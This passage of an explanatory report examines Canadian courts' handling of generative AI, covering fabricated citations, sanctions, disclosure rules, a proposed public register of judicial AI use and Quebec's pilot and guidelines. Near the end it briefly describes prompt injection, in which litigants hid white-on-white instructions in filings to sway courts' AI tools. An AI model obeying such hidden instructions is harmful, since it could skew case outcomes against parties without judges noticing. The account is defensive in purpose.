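The most direct danger is that a judge relies on an invented case and decides a dispute wrongly, and other judges may then rely on that decision. Salyzyn listed further harms that follow even when the court catches the error. It wastes judges' limited time and reduces public confidence in lawyers, and some people may conclude that they would do better without a lawyer. Other lawyers may become too afraid to use AI, which she considered the wrong reaction because it is already reaching them through their software, their clients and the evidence in their cases.

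In 2023 Salyzyn had asked why courts did not simply check citations, but by 2025 she saw the time judges spend on bad AI material as a serious burden, which brought her closer to Grossman's position. She still wanted judges to check, and even called for some "judicial hyper-vigilance", because generative AI also makes subtle legal errors.

Salyzyn wanted law societies and bar associations to keep publicising their guidance and to offer free or low-cost courses. She asked judges who find this material to consider publishing written reasons, so that other lawyers see the consequences. She also wanted firms to have policies on whether and when staff may use AI and when they must disclose it, and lawyers who outsource research to put similar terms in the contract. These policies are compatible with her doubts about disclosure to courts, since a lawyer who signs a factum has reason to ask how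 a colleague wrote it. *Ko v. Li* seemed to illustrate the need for such policies until Lee's admission, but the advice is still sensible for firms with staff.

She also thought that guidance should deal with how people's judgement changes as they work with AI tools, and that telling lawyers to verify the output, or to "add human and stir", was not enough. This is the least developed of her proposals, though probably the most important if Alimardani is right.

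Publishing reasons will deter lawyers only if the consequences they report are serious, and often they are not. Tom Macintosh Zheng, a former litigator and co-founder of the website Courtready, tracks Canadian decisions on AI misuse. His *Inconsistent consequences* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) examines 177 of them, most involving self-represented litigants. The court or tribunal imposed no sanction in 60, gave a warning in 82 and did something more serious in 35. Parties with lawyers fared worse, receiving a serious sanction 44.4% of the time. Five lawyers had to pay costs themselves, for a total of $18,450, but one of them owed $17,550 of that. The other four paid an average of $225, less than many lawyers charge for an hour, so bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent.

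Penalties may be getting heavier. In June 2026 the Law Society Tribunal ordered Shahryar Mazaheri, a suspended lawyer, to pay the law society $31,150 in costs, apparently a Canadian record for AI misuse. Mazaheri represented himself and used the chatbot Grok to prepare motions against his suspension. Salyzyn had called this the first reported Canadian case of a lawyer submitting such material in a disciplinary hearing (Carolino, 2026, *Lawyer admits to using AI, insufficiently verifying output*).

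### How many cases there are

Salyzyn took her figures from a worldwide database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris. It listed just over 150 cases when she wrote in June 2025 and 1,522 by the end of May 2026. Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, and a few in which AI use remained an allegation. For Canada, Salyzyn reported one case involving a lawyer and three involving self-represented litigants in 2024. In 2025 there were 10 cases involving lawyers and 36 involving self-represented litigants.

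Courtready's count, which covers only Canada, is higher. It included seven decisions for 2024, 87 for 2025 and 74 for 2026 as of mid-June, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). Lawyers were responsible in 32 of these 168 decisions.

The totals differ partly because the two databases count different things. Courtready includes any decision in which a court or tribunal flagged a nonexistent case, even if nobody established that AI was the source. *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) explains that AI was not established as the source in 29 of the first 111 decisions. Salyzyn also took her figures before 2025 ended, and decisions can take months to surface. Courtready's total for 2025 rose from 80 in March to 87 in June. The databases are also no longer independent, since Charlotin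 credits Courtready for many of his recent Canadian entries.

Both men also develop software that checks citations, so they have an interest in drawing attention to the problem, but their databases are public and anyone can look up the decisions. A bigger limitation is that they can count only the fabricated citations that judges notice and write about, so the true number must be higher. Some of the increase may come from judges looking harder. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so the counts cannot show whether the people who use it are becoming more or less careful.

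### What a disclosure rule can do

*Hussein* is the only one of the four cases that tests Salyzyn's 2023 objections, because the court had a disclosure rule and the lawyer ignored it. The court did not get the warning that Grossman thought courts might be entitled to. It discovered the problem by looking for the cases, as Salyzyn had said courts could. The court would have had to check the citations even if the lawyer had made an honest declaration. Macintosh Zheng points out that a declaration tells a judge that someone used AI but not whether the citations are real.

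The disclosure rule was still of some use, because the lawyer's failure to declare was the court's main reason for awarding costs. One breach is also weak evidence against a rule. Judges don't need to write about lawyers who declare AI use and have checked every case, so those successes don't appear in the databases. Ontario relied instead on its certification rule for factums, which did not stop Lee. McCarthy Tétrault's *Deterring AI Hallucinations* (2025) explains that this rule was at issue in her first contempt proceeding. If *Hussein* were proof that disclosure rules fail, *Ko v. Li* would be proof that certification fails too.

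*Hussein* has little bearing on Salyzyn's complaint about vagueness. The Federal Court's May 2024 notice covers content "created or generated directly by AI". This wording is much narrower than Manitoba's and Yukon's, and seems to exclude ordinary database searches. Salyzyn may well have been right about the 2023 directions even if a narrower rule is worth having.

If courts check citations, as she suggested, but confirm only that the cases exist, they will miss false quotations. In March 2026 Myers received a factum that cited real cases correctly but quoted passages that do not appear in them. He wrote in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Kapahi Real Estate Inc. v. Elite Real Estate Club of Toronto Inc* (2026) that this might be "the next generation of AI hallucinations". Finding the error required looking for the quoted words in the decisions. By June, Macintosh Zheng had found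 28 Canadian decisions about AI misuse other than fictitious citations, which he described in Slaw's *Beyond Fake Cases*. In some of them, litigants had submitted a chatbot's output as evidence. Grossman had said in 2023 that faked evidence worried her more than faked precedents, though she was thinking of images and recordings.

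## Judges' use of AI: subtle errors, secrecy and a public register

### Corrosive risks

By late 2024, Canadian courts had issued roughly a dozen notices about litigants' use of AI, and the Canadian Judicial Council had told judges that they may not delegate decisions to a computer program. Salyzyn supported both steps. In *Canadian Courts and Generative AI*, published in Slaw in December 2024, she argued that courts had paid too little attention to more routine uses, such as transcripts, summaries and legal research. She called the dangers of these uses "corrosive risks" because each error may be small but the damage can build up. People tend to call such uses "assistive" and assume that the risk is low.

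Salyzyn's first example was transcription. Journalists had reported that an AI tool popular with medical professionals regularly invented text. She wrote that a doctor checking such a transcript would remember whether the patient had mentioned seeing an alien, but perhaps not whether the pain started in the foot or the calf. Judges can replay the recording before relying on testimony, but they may not bother if they don't know how fallible the tool is. An error in testimony they never quote can still affect what they think of the witness.

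Judges might also ask AI to summarise the facts and then use part of the summary in a decision. Salyzyn cited research showing that when ChatGPT wrote reference letters, it favoured words like "expert" for men and "beauty" for women. A summary of testimony could be slanted in the same way even if every fact in it were correct. Human review is a weak safeguard against this because checking the facts would not reveal a loaded adjective.

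An AI tool used for legal research might replace "reasonable person" with "fair person". The two mean much the same in conversation, but the test in negligence law is whether someone took the care that a reasonable person would have taken. A judge who asked what a fair person would have done could reach a different result, and later judges might follow it. Salyzyn said she had come across subtle legal errors even in tools designed for legal research.

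Her last example would remain a problem even if the tools became accurate. A research tool that answers questions, instead of just listing cases, follows developer instructions that users usually cannot see. These instructions may determine which precedents and commentary it gives priority to and what it emphasises. If a tool prioritises heavily cited decisions, for instance, a judge may never learn of a newer line of cases that departs from them.

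The Canadian Judicial Council had already warned about commercial influence. The first of the seven principles in its guidelines is to protect judicial independence, including from commercial systems that may put efficiency ahead of justice, according to *AI will not be judging you*, a summary by the law firm Torys. Salyzyn added an explanation of how such influence could occur through a routine search.

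Most of her evidence was indirect, drawn from medicine, reference letters and a hypothetical. Canadian courts have since tested some of these tools. The Action Committee on Modernizing Court Operations, a national body that advises courts, describes several trials in its *Repository of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiatives in Canadian Courts and Tribunals*. Prince Edward Island's court service found AI transcripts too poor to use even as first drafts, while British Columbia's found in early tests that the technology worked fairly well and that bad audio caused more trouble than accents. The Prince Edward Island result is less worrying from Salyzyn's point of view because staff noticed the problem. She was concerned about transcripts good enough that people stop checking them.

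### A suspected case in Quebec

In June 2025 Salyzyn wrote in Slaw that she knew of no reported decision in which a judge had inadvertently relied on a fictitious authority. The following March, *La Presse* reported that a Quebec Superior Court judgment appeared to contain one. It was a commercial fraud case with more than $120 million at stake. The defendants have appealed and allege that the judge cited Supreme Court of Canada case law that does not exist, according to CBA National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?*

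Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI. A judge could instead copy a false citation from a party's written argument. In September 2026, the Canadian Press article *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* still described AI use as only a possibility.

In a separate Quebec case that has got further, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award on 22 April 2026 because the arbitrator had relied on nonexistent cases and commentary that were central to his reasoning. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) points out that the ruling's guidance also extends to judges' decisions. Both cases involve the kind of glaring error that Salyzyn had expected courts to catch easily, so we can learn little from them about subtle errors.

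### The Court AI Register

Salyzyn's main proposal, made in *Towards Transparency* (Slaw, April 2026), was a Court AI Register, a public list of the ways Canadian courts and judges use AI. At the time, a few Canadian courts had announced AI tools or trials. Others had authorised judges to use particular tools without, to her knowledge, telling the public, and some judges were experimenting on their own. She knew of no Canadian judgment in which the judge acknowledged using AI.

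Her model was the federal government's AI Register, which opened in November 2025 and had 409 entries when she wrote. The listed systems, some still in development, have uses ranging from identifying insects on sticky traps to streamlining passport processing. Each entry includes the system's purpose, vendor, data sources and results. The government released the register as a deliberately basic first version and then asked the public how to improve it.

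Salyzyn's main reason was public confidence. The Supreme Court of Canada has called openness "a principal component of the legitimacy of the judicial process". She acknowledged that the Court was writing about access to proceedings, a different matter, and that judges have never had to disclose what software is on their computers. She answered that AI can now do work that only people could do before. A tool that drafts part of a judge's reasons or summarises the evidence can affect the outcome even though the judge makes the decision. She also thought secrecy could backfire on courts that use little AI, because people may imagine they use a lot.

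Her second reason was judicial independence. She again pointed to developers' hidden choices, and added that AI companies want courts as customers. A company that gives a court free licences gains legitimacy from having judges as users. The public cannot assess that influence without knowing which companies' tools the judges use.

The register would be voluntary. A university or respected legal non-profit could host it, courts would submit entries, and chief justices would gather information about individual judges' use of AI. Salyzyn conceded that it was still necessary to decide where to house the register, what counts as AI, how much detail to require and how to cover individual judges as well as institutions. She thought even an incomplete register would be a start.

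She also considered whether disclosure would have a "chilling effect", with judges giving up useful tools to avoid scrutiny. She said that nobody knows, and that disclosure could equally encourage use, since courts could learn from one another's successes. She thought it would be good if scrutiny deterred some judges from risky uses. She said the purpose was not "naming and shaming", because overloaded courts have good reason to look for tools that save time.

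Judicial independence also protects judges from their own courts' leadership, so judges may object to telling a chief justice how they prepare their decisions, even if the register publishes only totals. Salyzyn did not discuss this difficulty.

Part of the register already exists. The Action Committee's repository, current to 27 February 2026, describes AI projects at courts and tribunals and invites others to send in information. It is far smaller than the federal register and does not cover judges' individual use. Its coverage of institutions is also incomplete. It has entries for four courts or court services but omits Nova Scotia's Court of Appeal, which tested AI-generated case summaries from November 2024 to March 2025 and then adopted them permanently.

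The Nova Scotia project appears in a survey by the magazine Canadian Lawyer. The survey is probably the best available indication of how courts would respond to a voluntary register. Mach (2026), in *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, reports that 21 of 51 courts replied, some in detail and others with little more than a link to a published notice. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to answer the specific questions but said it follows the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines. Eleven courts said those guidelines influence how their judges approach AI. Only three had rules for law clerks, who often do judges' research.

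By Mach's count, 21 courts had published guidance for lawyers and litigants. Courts have disclosed less about their own use of AI. The Ontario Court of Justice, which did not take part in the survey, has eight pages of interim guidance on AI for its judges and justices of the peace, but the public cannot read it, according to Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts*. At the June 2026 event where the guidance came up, Justice Jill Presser of Ontario's Superior Court said courts should be "very transparent" about how they will and will not use AI. Salyzyn holds the same general view, although Presser was not endorsing a register.

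### What the Quebec pilot made public

The Superior Court of Québec has already disclosed much of what Salyzyn wants to know. It published its rules in *Artificial intelligence governance framework* (2025) before starting a pilot, and the pilot's results in *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). From 8 December 2025 to 16 March 2026, 22 volunteer judges had access to nine AI assistants, each for a specific task such as translating a passage or finding a provision of the Criminal Code. The court barred them from using the assistants to draft judgments or interpret the law.

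The judges used the tools in 893 sessions, more than half of them with the writing assistant. In the court's surveys, 84% considered AI compatible with the judicial function and 89% wanted to keep using the tools. These results are favorable, but the judges had volunteered and only 19 answered the final survey.

Publicity evidently did not deter these judges, which is some evidence against a chilling effect. But the court published only totals and kept each judge's conversations private, even from its leadership. Judges might react differently if they had to report their own use.

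The publications also let outsiders check the court's promises. In the framework, the court said it would host all data only in Canada. In its results, it admitted that it could not fully guarantee this. It also reported that Microsoft, which supplied the underlying platform, had released an update partway through that changed how the assistants behaved, so staff had to retest everything. The update supports Salyzyn's concern about private developers and shows that a register entry could go out of date even if the court changed nothing.

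The trial provides less evidence about corrosive risks. Staff who tested the tools with 90 prepared questions found that the assistant meant to verify citations had invented an answer. Mach reports fewer than ten documented hallucinations across all the sessions, but that count includes only the errors people noticed. The court also reported that no judge said AI had influenced a decision. That is reassuring about deliberate reliance, but a judge might not notice being influenced by a slanted phrase.

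### Shadow AI

Judges can use AI tools that their court has not provided. Shadow AI is the use of AI tools within an organisation that has not approved them or does not know about them. Salyzyn mentioned it briefly in 2024 and devoted a Slaw column, *Shadow AI*, to it on 26 August 2026.

Salyzyn acknowledged that nobody can measure AI use that judges do not disclose. Her main evidence was a 2024 UNESCO survey of judges around the world. The vast majority had no official access to AI tools through their work, and 83% of those who used AI said they had found free or commercial tools on their own. That percentage covers only the judges who used AI, so it does not show how many judges use shadow AI, in Canada or anywhere else. More direct Canadian evidence comes from the Superior Court of Québec, which reported that by 2024 several of its judges were already using AI personally without oversight.

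Salyzyn's first concern was data security. She cited IBM's 2026 report on data breaches, in which the figure for security incidents involving an organisation's shadow AI rose from 20% to 43% in a year. The figure covers organisations generally, so it shows a growing danger but not how often courts lose data. In a court, a judge could paste a draft judgment into a free translation site, and the company that runs the site could learn the result before the parties do.

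Unapproved tools can also introduce errors when someone uses them without the judge's knowledge. In one American case, a judge explained that fake quotations had got into an opinion because a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without saying so.

Salyzyn next discussed watermarks, hidden patterns that mark text as AI-generated. Earlier that month Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had announced that its future models would watermark their text to comply with European Union law. Salyzyn expected other companies to follow. The public might then be able to check published judgments for AI use even when they contain no errors. She thought the discovery of AI use would be most damaging where a court had publicly said its judges did not use AI in that way.

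She noted that watermarks may not work well and that people may find ways to remove them. Even a reliable watermark would show only that a model had probably helped write the text. A judge who used AI to translate a finished paragraph might look just as suspicious as one who had asked it who should win. This strengthens the case for disclosure, because a court that has already explained which uses it allows can more easily answer such suspicions.

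The last danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document to manipulate any AI that reads it. In May 2026 a Brazilian court fined two lawyers for putting white text on a white background in a petition to influence AI tools. The court's AI system found the text and blocked the document. In August a self-represented litigant in Connecticut tried something similar in tiny white type. That court did not use AI, and someone found the text after noticing odd gaps on the page.

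Both attempts failed, and Salyzyn accepted that most lawyers and litigants would never make one. But she argued that later attempts could be missed, because a court can add detectors to a tool it has approved but not to one it does not know a judge is using. A successful attack could change the result of a case without the judge finding out.

She wanted every court to have a policy that limits judges and their staff to approved tools, explains how to use them safely and expressly forbids shadow AI. Since some people will break the rules anyway, she also suggested that courts have someone independent check finished judgments for false citations and invented quotations. This check is practical and would work whatever the source of the error, but it would not detect a biased summary or a judge's reliance on a poor selection of cases.

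### Quebec's guidelines for judges

Five days later the heads of Quebec's four courts signed joint guidelines, the *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. The guidelines advise judges not to use generative AI to reason about the law, weigh evidence or write the analysis in a decision. Judges may consider it for limited tasks, such as translating their own texts (but not draft judgments) or producing a strictly descriptive summary of testimony. The courts also warn that parties' documents may contain hidden instructions.

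Salyzyn had recommended that the courts forbid unapproved tools, but they did not. They said that no approved tool was available, although the Superior Court had announced in April that it planned to make its most popular assistants permanent. In the meantime, judges must make sure that an outside tool will not train on what they enter, and the courts recommend not using it when in doubt.

Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who studies how to make law more accessible, agreed with the substance of Quebec's judicial AI guidelines but called them unworkable. In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), he objected that judges cannot enter confidential information or case notes into AI tools, and that the courts do not explain how to check a party's document before using it. He also thought limiting AI to descriptive summaries wasted its ability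 to point out inconsistencies. The exception for summaries may be too permissive in light of Salyzyn's 2024 argument, because a summary can report who said what in the right order and still use biased wording.

Judges can use an optional checklist to consider whether "hypothetical disclosure" of their AI use would harm public confidence. The guidelines don't require them to disclose it. The courts say they may list the tools they use in a separate document, which could become a small register if they publish it.

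Salyzyn expressed some sympathy for judges in a podcast that September. CBA National Magazine's *Evolving use and misuse* (2026) reports her saying that judges face heavy scrutiny and cannot respond freely to criticism, so some may support transparency in principle but see practical problems with it. She still wanted courts to write and publish policies on judges' use of AI, and named the Quebec Superior Court as one of the few that had been open about its use.

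### Disclosure by judges and by litigants

In 2023 Salyzyn doubted that courts should make litigants disclose their use of AI. She did not return to those doubts when she proposed the register, but the two positions are compatible in principle. The other side can challenge a litigant's argument before a judge accepts it and gives it legal force, whereas a judgment binds the parties and the loser's main remedy is an expensive appeal. Judges also exercise public power, which gives people a stronger claim to know how they work. The register would also be voluntary and would not require a declaration in every judgment.

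Her practical objections are harder to set aside, because AI is as hard to define in judges' software as in litigants'. Yet in 2026 she listed the definition among the details to sort out later. That is reasonable while the register is voluntary, because a court that misunderstands the definition only submits a poor entry, whereas a litigant who misunderstands a compulsory direction may face a penalty. If courts made reporting compulsory for judges, they would need the precision she asked for in 2023.

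A register would also miss AI use that people do not disclose. In August 2025, in *Generative AI and Self-Represented Litigants in Canada*, Salyzyn wrote that even courts with disclosure rules probably lack a clear picture of these litigants' AI use, because they cannot reliably detect it unless something goes wrong. (Few bodies have such rules. Law360 Canada published a 2026 count of 19, or 7.6% of the Canadian courts and tribunals its contributors were tracking.) A judge who uses ChatGPT against court policy is similarly unlikely to report it to the chief justice. The register would therefore reveal more about approved tools than about shadow AI, where Salyzyn thinks some of the most serious risks are.
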